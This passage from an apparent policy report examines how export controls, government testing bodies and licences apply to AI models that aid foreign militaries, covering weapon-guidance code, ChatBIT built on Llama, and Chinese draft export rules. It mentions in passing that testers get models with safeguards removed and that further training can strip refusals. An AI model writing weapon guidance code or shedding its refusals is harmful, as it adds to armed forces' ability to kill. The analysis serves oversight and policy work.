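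The government's best argument rests on the older doctrine of deemed exports, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Reddie suggests that the June letter extends this reasoning by treating access to a model as similar to access to technical knowledge. Mayer Brown objects that the EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter never identified that item. A general-purpose model is required for hardly any of the thousands of products it is useful for.

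A model's outputs may be easier to control than access to the model. If Claude writes guidance software and sends it to a drone team in Russia, a specific file has crossed a border, and the control lists already include software and technical data for guiding weapons. On this view, it wouldn't matter whether the model itself had been exported. BIS would still have to decide whether the exporter was the company whose server produced the file or the customer who asked for it, and whether ordinary tracking code is specialised enough to be on a list. Information that is already public is generally outside the EAR, but a program newly written for one particular drone would hardly qualify.

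### What the end-use controls already cover

If BIS or a court decided that a model's answers could be exports, conventional military uplift would fall under several existing rules that apply based on who will use an item or what they will use it for. The EAR sections in this table, the ITAR and the EU's dual-use regulation differ a good deal in whom they cover.

| Rule | Recipients | Work covered | What the provider has to know |
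|---|---|---|---|
| EAR 744.21, military end use | China, Russia and a few other countries | Making, maintaining or operating military equipment; most supplies to armed forces and national police | That the item is meant, even partly, for such a use or user |
| EAR 744.22, military intelligence | The same group, plus countries such as Iran and North Korea | Equipment and support for the intelligence and reconnaissance bodies of armed forces | The same |
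| EAR 744.3, rockets and drones | Countries of missile concern, including China, Russia, Yemen and Saudi Arabia | Rockets and drones with a range of 300 km or more | The same, or that it cannot determine the range |
| EAR 744.6, activities of US persons | Broadly as for military intelligence and missiles | Services as well as goods | That the service may assist such a use |
| ITAR, defence services | Every foreign country | Help with designing, making, repairing or using weapons; military training | Nothing, for civil penalties |
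| EU Regulation 2021/821, article 4 | Countries under an arms embargo | Parts for weapons and equipment for producing them | That the item is intended for such a use |

Section 744.21 restricts exports to certain foreign militaries, but for China it applies only to listed items, which may not include a general-purpose model. Section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence, covers every item subject to the EAR. It would apply to a Chinese reconnaissance unit that used a model to sort intercepted messages, but probably not to the designer of the anti-torpedo system, because a naval engineering project is not an intelligence body.

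Section 744.6 forbids Americans to perform, without a licence, a service that they know may assist foreign military intelligence in the listed countries, whether or not any controlled item moves. An American developer that knew a Chinese army intelligence unit was among its customers would therefore need a licence to go on serving it, regardless of how the dispute over whether model access is an export is settled. The section is of little use for an ordinary artillery or drone unit, unless the work concerns the longer-range rockets and drones.

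The rule on rockets and drones fits the Yemeni cell best. Yemen is not on the short list of countries for military end use, so that section would not have applied to the Houthis. But Yemen is a country of missile concern, and the planned range of the cell's ballistic missile is far over the rule's limit. Unusually, the rule also requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item is for a rocket or drone in such a country but can't determine the range. The exporter still doesn't have to find out how much its help improves the weapon. The rule also would not cover a short-range attack drone of the kind Ukraine uses if the exporter knew its range.

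Except for the missile rule, these parts of the EAR do not cover uninvolved states or allies. If the third state, which has three guidance engineers, is not on a list, the EAR's military end-use rules allow an American company to help it without permission.

### The ITAR and help to allies

Under the ITAR, an American needs the State Department's approval before providing a "defence service", which includes helping a foreign person to design, develop, produce, test, repair or use a weapon. This applies even if the foreign person is from an allied country, such as Poland or Japan, and even if the American uses only public information. The definition also covers training foreign forces, including "military advice" and instruction through "media of all kinds", so it extends beyond weapon design to planning operations.

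US export law restricts the help that people give to allies as well as to adversaries. An American consultant who spent a week improving the guidance software of a Polish attack drone would need approval. Allies do get easier terms, and since 2024 approved organisations in Australia and Britain have been able to receive most defence services without a licence, but by default help to an ally needs permission. The law may also restrict help to allies when an AI model provides it.

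It is unsettled whether a company furnishes assistance when its model answers a question automatically. The argument for saying so is that a company needing approval for an employee's advice should not be able to avoid the requirement by selling the same advice from a machine that it trained, operates and charges for. Unlike a restriction on exporting software, the rule on services applies even if no item changes hands, so keeping the weights in the United States is no defence.

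A chatbot's reply may not count as a defence service under the ITAR, because no one at the company chooses to help or even knows what the customer asked. Textbooks, search engines and engineering software all contribute to foreign weapons, and the State Department does not treat every sale of them as a defence service. The State Department wrote the ITAR with people in mind, and companies would find it nearly impossible to comply if every chatbot reply were a possible violation. Reddie says only that the ITAR may also be relevant, and neither the State Department nor a court seems to have published a decision on whether it covers chatbot replies.

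A sensible line would probably depend on how specific the help is. A general explanation of how a tracking filter works resembles a textbook. Claude's help to the Yemeni cell with software for a particular rocket is much closer to what the consultant does. A negotiated sale to a foreign defence ministry is even easier to classify, because people at the company agree to supply the assistance and know what it is for.

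It is unsettled whether an AI model's help with weapons work counts as a defence service under the ITAR. If it does, AI companies would have a reason to look for such work among their foreign customers, because they can face civil penalties for violations they didn't know about, as they can under sanctions. The ITAR also require anyone who knows of an actual or proposed transfer of defence articles or services to a proscribed country, such as China or Russia, to inform the State Department immediately. If Claude's work on the anti-torpedo system was a defence service, Anthropic may have had to report it, whatever its own policy on sharing information. That legal duty would not oblige the company to measure the uplift.

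### The EU's catch-all

EU law has a similar end-use control but gives the exporter a different task. Under article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, national authorities can require a licence for an unlisted item if it may be intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must notify its authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. If supplying an AI model counted as exporting an item, a European developer that discovered a Russian drone maker among its customers would have to tell its government.

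The EU regulation defines export to include making software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU. This clearly fits a download of weights but fits a conversation with a hosted model less well, for the same reasons as in the United States. The EU also controls technical assistance, including advice given electronically, but only where it relates to items on the dual-use list. Here too, the provider must notify only if it knows of the military purpose.

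The EU's catch-all defines military use narrowly, as building items into weapons, using equipment and components to develop, produce or maintain weapons, or using unfinished products in a weapons plant. Guidance code for a drone could qualify, but help with choosing targets or planning an attack probably would not. The American section on military end use, by contrast, includes support for operating weapons. The EU's catch-all also leaves out allies and most uninvolved states. Whether it covers China is uncertain, because the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration.

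### What anyone has to find out

US law treats conventional uplift as a reason for control. The Export Control Reform Act makes it national policy to restrict items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US security. This is close to the definition of uplift, and it is not limited to weapons of mass destruction. When a company applies for a licence, officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy can review what the item would do for the recipient. They have staff and intelligence that no AI developer can match, including estimates of what a foreign army can do without the item.

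But someone must first apply for a license. Exporters must not ignore warning signs or deliberately avoid learning the facts, and BIS infers knowledge from conscious disregard of facts. Under its standing guidance, an exporter has no general duty to investigate what a customer tells it unless there are warning signs. BIS tightened its expectations in May 2025 with guidance issued the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. The compliance company Kharon interprets that guidance to mean that firms should learn about Chinese military-intelligence users and screen for hidden Chinese ownership. These checks concern who the customer is, and they apply mostly to chip customers.

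A knowledge standard can also discourage testing and monitoring. A developer that searches its users' conversations and finds weapons work can't lawfully keep serving those users, while one that never looks may stay within the law unless it receives obvious signs of such work. BIS could reduce the incentive not to look by listing warning signs for companies that sell access to models, such as repeated requests for terminal guidance code from an account in a country of concern.

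Officials can stop an export with much less information than they would need to measure its military effect. Commerce did not have to determine what any army would gain before it wrote to Anthropic, and the November rule gave BIS additional power to send is-informed letters about chips and servers. The 2018 statute also exempts most export decisions from the ordinary procedures for public comment and court review. But under the same statute, the government is supposed to invite comments before it identifies an emerging technology for control, and to consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether a control would work. No such assessment of Mythos or Fable seems to have appeared.

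The government has people who could do the technical part of an assessment. Hoefer notes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, already examines leading models before release, some with their safeguards removed, but that no published standard links its findings to restrictions. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control with technical parameters, so that every developer would know what concerns the government. Such a control could in principle cover performance on weapon guidance. BIS would then need a test and a threshold, and developers would need to run the test to know whether they had to apply for a licence.

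Without such a control, the review of "military potential" may never start for an AI model. A company that believes access is not an export has no reason to file an application when it sells a foreign army an ordinary subscription, so the officials who could judge how much the army gains never see the sale.

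## Government testers with a military remit

One group of US officials can test a model's military abilities without waiting for an export licence application. On 20 November 2024, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The taskforce brings together experts from several agencies, and its announced subjects include "conventional military capabilities". Its remit is the strongest evidence that no gap exists, at least on paper, because a government body had this subject almost two years before Anthropic published its drone tests.

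### What the taskforce was set up to do

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, announced the taskforce in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. According to the announcement, members would develop new tests, assess national security risks together and try to break models' safeguards. The list also includes nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

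The taskforce's members make it unusually well suited to studying military uplift. They include the Defense Department, with its office for adopting AI, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The other members are the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce could use the Defense Department's and the NSA's intelligence on foreign armies to turn a test score into an estimate of uplift.

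NIST said the taskforce's purpose was to maintain American leadership and prevent "adversaries from misusing American innovation". That purpose doesn't cover military gains by allies or uninvolved states. The announcement sets no deadline, doesn't define conventional military capabilities and doesn't commit the taskforce to testing any particular model. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security*, written for readers who follow the US military, omits conventional capabilities from its list of the taskforce's subjects.

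NIST presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25), which required the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The law firm Fenwick lists what the tests had to cover, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that act maliciously on their own. The Energy Department was given nuclear and radiological testing, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. Conventional weapons are on neither list. The institute could recommend benchmarks for other activities it considered relevant to national security, so it was free to add conventional military work, but the memorandum didn't require it to.

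The institute also had no duty to examine what the US armed forces gained from AI models. According to the law firm Covington (2024), its testing responsibilities did not cover AI systems used for national security, which came under a separate framework.

### What became of the taskforce and the memorandum

After the change of administration, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, and by May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to a note that NIST added to the original announcement.

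In June 2026 President Trump replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinds the earlier memorandum's associated guidance and mentions neither CAISI nor the taskforce. Nobody seems to have announced an end to the taskforce, but it no longer has a presidential instruction behind it, and its military remit now appears to depend on the discretion of the officials who run it.

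Other duties in NSPM-11 come closer to covering conventional uplift than anything in NSM-25's lists. The Director of National Intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens US security, including its "applications and uses". If China's army used a Chinese model to sort reconnaissance photographs, American analysts would have good reason to study the result. The duty less clearly covers a foreign army's use of Claude, because the text refers to foreign technologies. In either case, the assessment would rely on intelligence about an army that already had the model, so it would come too late to inform the decision to release it.

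The memorandum orders agencies to identify "mission areas where AI can enhance operational effectiveness" for the United States' own forces. This is close to a duty to assess uplift, but its purpose is to gain more uplift. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must also write standard methods for testing AI in national security work, and the government is to plan an AI test range. The memorandum's testing requirements cover whether systems are secure, reliable and under control.

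These instructions give the department's testers mixed incentives. If a commercial model wrote excellent guidance code, the testers would have found an ability that an adversary could exploit and that their own department has orders to buy quickly. They might report both the risk and the military value. But a department that wants the model for its own forces has less reason to ask the developer to remove the ability, and might prefer that the developer restrict foreign customers instead.

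### How models reach the testers

CAISI obtains models through voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated earlier partnerships. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

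Developers often give testers versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. This is particularly useful for weapons work, because testers learn little about what a determined user could get from a model if it refuses to write guidance code. The arrangements would therefore allow a serious test of conventional military uplift, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes their focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The only consequence of a bad result that NIST mentions is "voluntary product improvements".

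The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second route. It requires the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

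Cyber is the only capability that the order requires anyone to measure. A model could be the best in the world at weapon guidance and still fall outside the order because it was mediocre at hacking. That combination is unlikely in a general-purpose model, since both tasks depend on writing good code, so the NSA will probably receive most of the models that matter under the order. But no one is required to test those models on weapon guidance, such as steering a drone.

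A developer may decline to take part. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it "voluntary in form", and an analysis on Mondaq expresses doubt that it is voluntary in practice. Commerce sent Anthropic the June letter even though the company had given officials an early look at its new model. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. A company seeing this might well cooperate to avoid something worse, but both events arose from worries about cyberattack, so they put little pressure on developers to submit to a weapons test.

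The order does not require anyone to act on a bad result. The agencies may share their findings with developers "as appropriate" and help choose which partners get early access. To stop or restrict a release, they would need another power, such as the export controls that Commerce used in June.

The scheme's details might go further than the order. Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor, which expected it to mirror evaluations already under way. But only a select group of companies would know its contents (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026), and the order does not require publication (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

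### What the testers have published

CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models, and such evaluations can substitute for testing a foreign army's tools directly. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites two on DeepSeek, from September 2025 and May 2026, and credits CAISI with comparing Chinese models with American ones and exposing security flaws that businesses should know about. The 2025 evaluation tested DeepSeek's models on coding, mathematics, science and cyber tasks, and on how easily an attacker could misuse or hijack them. It did not test targeting or weapon guidance.

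That omission is more informative than the same omission would be for an American model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could test them on anything without the company's permission or a confidentiality agreement. China's army could download the same weights. If CAISI had wanted to publish even a rough measure of conventional military ability, DeepSeek's models would have been a convenient place to start.

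Since June 2026, CAISI's silence has been much harder to interpret. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order, and that it would probably continue testing internally. Later that month, Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Officials had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

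Public work on measuring uplift has continued. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Scale tested about 30 leading models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. The researchers wanted to know how much a novice could gain from a model, but accuracy measures that only indirectly.

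DualChem is still a useful precedent. Its designers published the overall results and withheld the questions, partly so that developers could not train their models on them. The centre could do the same with questions about guidance, jamming or target recognition, but it would have to assume that the user is a trained engineer rather than a novice.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, is draft guidance for measuring uplift and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.) Commenters could ask for a baseline suited to such engineers. Guidance of this kind would make a military assessment easier to do well, but the centre wrote its earlier draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for "voluntary adoption", and the new one is unlikely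 to make testing compulsory.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of risks the institute would study. The institute has also published research on whether AI systems could escape human control and how well they persuade people. The government's examples did not include conventional weapons, and the institute does not seem to have published a test of how much AI models help with them.

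The government also said that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess the risks of advanced AI. Dstl's scientists work on weapons and know what British forces can already do, so they could supply the baseline that a developer lacks. But Dstl also runs Britain's main centre for defence against chemical and biological weapons, at Porton Down, so the government may have wanted the partnership even if it had no interest in testing for drones or targeting.

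No British law requires a developer to hand over a model, so the institute depends on cooperation, much as CAISI does. Unlike CAISI, it has published results steadily, so a general ban on publication can't explain why its published work doesn't cover conventional weapons. The institute could, however, be studying them with Dstl in secret.

### Whether secrecy explains the silence

The American taskforce may never have tested a model on conventional military work. Or it may have done so in a classified setting, as the agreements with developers allow, or have unclassified results that officials have chosen not to release. The small budget, the stated focus on other dangers and the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation make it somewhat more likely that the taskforce ran no such test. None of this is strong evidence, because the Defense Department could run and pay for its own tests, and would probably classify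 them from the start.

Government testers would be right to keep most of their results secret. A report on how much a model would improve a particular army's drones would have to include what US intelligence believes those drones can do now. The army could also learn from it which model to use. Anthropic could publish its hit rates fairly safely because it didn't know any army's baseline. A government estimate that included a baseline would be more useful but also more dangerous to publish. The lack of public results is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has run such tests.

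However, the government can keep results secret and still announce who must produce them. The June order makes the NSA and its partners responsible for measuring cyber ability, but classifies the process. NSM-25 publicly assigned nuclear testing to the Energy Department without requiring anyone to publish a weapon design. For conventional weapons, the only comparable public text is the phrase in the taskforce's announcement, which assigns the work to no agency and sets no deadline.

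The missing assignment may be in the classified annex that NSPM-11 called for within 90 days, by early September. The annex could order an agency to test every leading model for help with targeting and guidance. Such an order would create a duty inside the government, but developers would still have no known obligation to supply a model for that purpose, and the public could not tell whether officials had carried out the order. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety testing should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye". A government could meet much of that demand by confirming that the tests exist and saying who must respond to them.

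Outsiders could look for signs of testing even if the results are secret. An agency that tests weapon guidance needs simulators and guidance experts, so it might advertise jobs or sign contracts that mention them. Developers could report in their system cards that the government had tested a model for conventional military use, without giving the score. An auditor with a security clearance, such as an inspector general, could confirm in one unclassified sentence that an agency had run such tests in the past year. Secrecy would be a convincing explanation for the lack of published results if several of these signs appeared, but if none appeared over several years, it would look more likely that nobody was doing the work.

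If the tests had led officials to warn developers about a serious conventional capability, one might expect several developers to have added filters at about the same time. But Anthropic attributes its filters to misuse that it found itself, and OpenAI was still developing its protections for drone software months later. Either company could have acted on a secret warning, but neither has mentioned one.

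## Open-weight models in military hands

A developer that gets a warning from government testers can change its model or add filters, but only on the copies it controls. An army that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the old version. The first well-documented example is ChatBIT, a military chatbot that Chinese researchers built from Llama, a family of open-weight models from the US company Meta. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), published by Reuters on 1 November, describes ChatBIT based on a research paper from that June. Two of the three institutions behind the research paper were part of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences.

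The researchers took a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue to build ChatBIT, a tool intended to gather and process intelligence and supply reliable information for operational decisions. They reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but didn't say how they had measured this or whether the army used the tool. They left strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions for later.

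The base model was old as well as small. Pomfret and Pang identify it as Llama 2 and date its release to February 2023, but Meta released the original Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B, which would fit the original. GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* points out that Meta's top model was Llama 3.2 by the time of the Reuters story.

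Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (word fragments) that most models learn from. The comparison is a little unfair, because Llama had already learned from text on that scale and further training needs much less. Still, the paper doesn't show that the army gained anything, only that military researchers could obtain an American model and adapt it. Two researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, could do so too, and wrote of using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for aircraft.

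Meta's terms prohibited military use, and a company director told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Three days after the story, Meta announced that it was offering Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Through its ban, Meta had therefore chosen which armies to help, much as Anthropic does with its exceptions for approved governments. But because Llama's weights were open, Meta could not enforce its terms by closing accounts, as Anthropic can.

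### From Llama to DeepSeek

Chinese military buyers have since turned to domestic models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a report for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, draws on the army's procurement documents. Army experts quoted in the report want to connect DeepSeek's models to the whole chain from reconnaissance to command. Cheung and Lau also find that some powerful institutions in the army back DeepSeek while others are sceptical.

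Reuters saw a dozen Chinese army tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to its investigation as republished in Taipei Times (2025). NDTV's version, *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, adds that Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. China's defence ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to questions.

In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province issued a tender for a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, that had to "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models". Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* concludes from the tender that the army is exploring such models for cyber operations. A tender can establish little more than that, because it shows what the unit wanted but not whether anyone delivered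 it or whether DeepSeek made the trainees better.

Press summaries often go further. The Decoder wrote that the Chinese army is "systematically integrating" models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, in projects that include robot dogs and drone swarms that recognise targets. The evidence consists of research papers, patents and procurement documents. A patent or paper proves that somebody worked on an idea, but none of these records shows an open-weight model in a weapon in service. In June 2026 the US Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, as CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026) mentions. The listing is weaker evidence still, because it is an official judgement about two companies rather than a record of what the army does with Qwen.

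The army's demand for such help is better documented than its use of any model. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the army's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which concern AI for command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, reconnaissance and targeting. The requests were made before DeepSeek became famous in early 2025.

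Procurement records also miss the simplest use, because an officer in China or anywhere else can download free weights onto an office server without a contract. A country without such tenders may therefore have many military users. Third states do rely on Chinese weights for other purposes. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its national SEA-LION model to a Qwen base, according to National Law Review. Their armed forces could download the same files without Alibaba's knowledge.

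### Why licences and export rules lose their hold

RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, notes that Llama 3's terms also prohibited military applications but were still hard to enforce. Meta would first have to learn of a military use, which it did with ChatBIT only because the researchers published a paper. It would then have to sue a Chinese military institute, and even if it won, the institute would still have the weights. Users can also train a model further to remove its refusals. Some licences don't forbid military use at all. For example, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a standard text that permits use for any purpose.

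US export controls have a similar weakness, but by design. The EAR do not apply to most unclassified software and technology once someone has published it without restricting further distribution, and posting it on an open website is enough. The end-use controls and is-informed letters described earlier apply to items subject to the EAR, so they generally don't cover published weights.

An American company might need a licence to email private weights to a Chinese missile laboratory, but it wouldn't need one to post the same weights online, where that laboratory and everyone else could download them. The exemption makes more sense for textbooks and scientific papers, because a government gains little by controlling what its adversaries can already read, and researchers need to publish freely. Unlike a textbook, a model can also do some of an engineer's work.

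The government could narrow the exemption. Since 2020, the EAR has covered files that a 3D printer can use to make a gun, even when they are posted online. A similar rule for model weights would face a free-speech challenge. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, won rulings against the requirement that he get a licence to publish encryption code. It is unsettled whether judges would treat model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read, as speech.

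The exemption covers only what is public. If an American contractor trained Llama further on drone footage and kept the new weights private, export controls could apply to those weights. An American engineer who helped a Chinese military-intelligence unit adapt a free model could also breach the rule on services by US persons. Export controls can therefore apply to people who tailor an open model for an army, and that tailoring may provide much of the military value.

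### Who has to assess a model before its release

Testing an open-weight model after its release can help other states prepare, but by then nobody can withhold the model. For an assessment to lead to a restriction, the duty to assess has to apply before release.

No US law seems to require an assessment of conventional uplift. California's SB 53 doesn't list that risk, and it covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached that level, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, which cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI. Voluntary safety frameworks don't fill the gap, and none of the twelve that METR compared comes from a Chinese company.

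The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's figure. Training the largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so their developers would have to assess systemic risks if they offered the models in the EU, even free of charge. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not when a model poses systemic risk. As with closed models, a developer could find a defensible reason to exclude conventional uplift from the risks it assesses. If a Chinese company ignored the Act, the European Commission could fine it or restrict the model in Europe, but neither penalty would affect copies held by armies.

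### China's draft export catalogue

Of the three, only China has proposed treating the publication of weights as an export. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The law firm Akin summarises the entries in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

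The draft would prohibit the export of some AI technologies, including software that generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and high-performance AI agents for use in such systems. It would require a licence for others, including AI that finds software vulnerabilities, some agents that plan tasks or make game-theoretic decisions, AI chip designs, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

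Large models need a licence if they meet any of three conditions: at least 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on some measure of capability. These measures include general performance, safety and how often people call the model, so the last condition could cover almost any successful model. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

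How the draft treats a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign users. The commerce ministry explained the differences in answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026):

| Route to foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or a light version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | An export, with an automatic licence available |
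| Installation on other infrastructure abroad | An export that needs a licence |
| Publication of new weights | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The first row is the opposite of the US government's position in June, when it treated a foreigner's remote access to Anthropic's models as a controlled release. Under the fourth row, publishing weights would count as an export, but according to the ministry, the state would approve it practically as soon as the company reported it. That would leave officials no time to test what a model would add to a foreign army.

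One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue is in force, companies must register before exporting any listed technology and judge for themselves whether a listing applies. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives licensing model weights for use abroad as an example of an export that companies must register. The announcement doesn't name open publication among the activities that require registration, but the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

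Early practice supports that reading. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to state television reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. The form also includes questions about the recipient and the end use. A company selling weights to one foreign buyer can answer both, but anyone can download publicly released weights and use them for any purpose.

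*China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in Global Times, reports the ministry's stated worry that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might acquire the most dangerous technologies. Like the American safety frameworks, which focus on terrorists and hackers, this leaves out ordinary armies that want better drones. The catalogue does not cover transfers to China's own army, because domestic transfers are not exports.

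In the same week, China also issued new controls on drone-related goods. The equipment department of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, was involved in those controls, and it knows what a component would add to another country's drones. The AI proposal, according to Akin, came from the two civilian ministries and belongs to a body of law separate from China's dual-use controls. Military officials may have advised on it privately, but the announcement gives them no role.

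Public comments closed on 15 November. The ministries had apparently not published a final catalogue by early December, so the licence requirements, the exemption for public technology and the automatic licences were still proposals. As ChinaTalk notes, the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

Some developers have become more careful instead. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities before release. The proposed ban can't explain all of this caution, because Z.ai had already carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August. These cases show that a developer of open models can find a dangerous ability and weaken it before release.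 But none of the companies is reported to have done the same for weapons work. Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the models with reduced cyber abilities, still readily marked military targets in Vals' test.

### What restraint by one developer changes

If capable weights are free, a company that refuses military customers or keeps its own model closed may achieve little. The Chinese army's history with open models supports this. Its researchers adapted Llama in 2024, and by 2025 the army was naming DeepSeek in its tenders. If Meta had never published Llama, the army would probably be in much the same position today. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters in 2024 that he didn't see how anyone could keep China out of the "cookie jar".

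The argument assumes that the models an army can freely download are nearly as good as the ones it can't get. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models in May 2026, and judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older, as the National Law Review reports. How much such a lag matters depends on the project. A missile programme that takes five years can wait eight months for a better model, but a drone unit that rewrites its software every few weeks to get round new jamming would fight much of the war with the worse one.

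Open-weight models can also lag further behind on a particular task than they do in general. Kimi K3 and Opus 5 came out within days of each other, but in Anthropic's tests Kimi K3 was far behind at writing guidance code. It roughly matched the leading models at the easier targeting tasks. The argument from free alternatives is therefore strong for sorting intelligence but, for now, much weaker for guiding weapons.

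A model that is free to download still costs money to run. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they take up at least 1,000 gigabytes, which is too much for twelve of Nvidia's larger A100 chips to hold. China's army can find that hardware, and a small state could probably rent it, but a militia might have to settle for a smaller and weaker model.

The uplift attributed to a model also depends on the order of releases. Suppose that weapons using guidance code from the best free model hit their targets on 10% of launches, that a new open model raises this to 25%, and that a rival's open model reaches 26% a month later. The second developer can truthfully claim that its release changed almost nothing. The first can claim this only by arguing that the rival's model was coming anyway, so its own release merely brought the gain forward by a month. That argument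 may be right, but if each developer relies on the others' releases in this way, the capability of free models will keep rising without anyone having to assess the increase.

Even if the argument were entirely correct, it would remove only the reason for restraint. Governments would still need to know what the free models can do for an army, and they can download and test them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models.

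## Microsoft and OpenAI technology in the Israeli military

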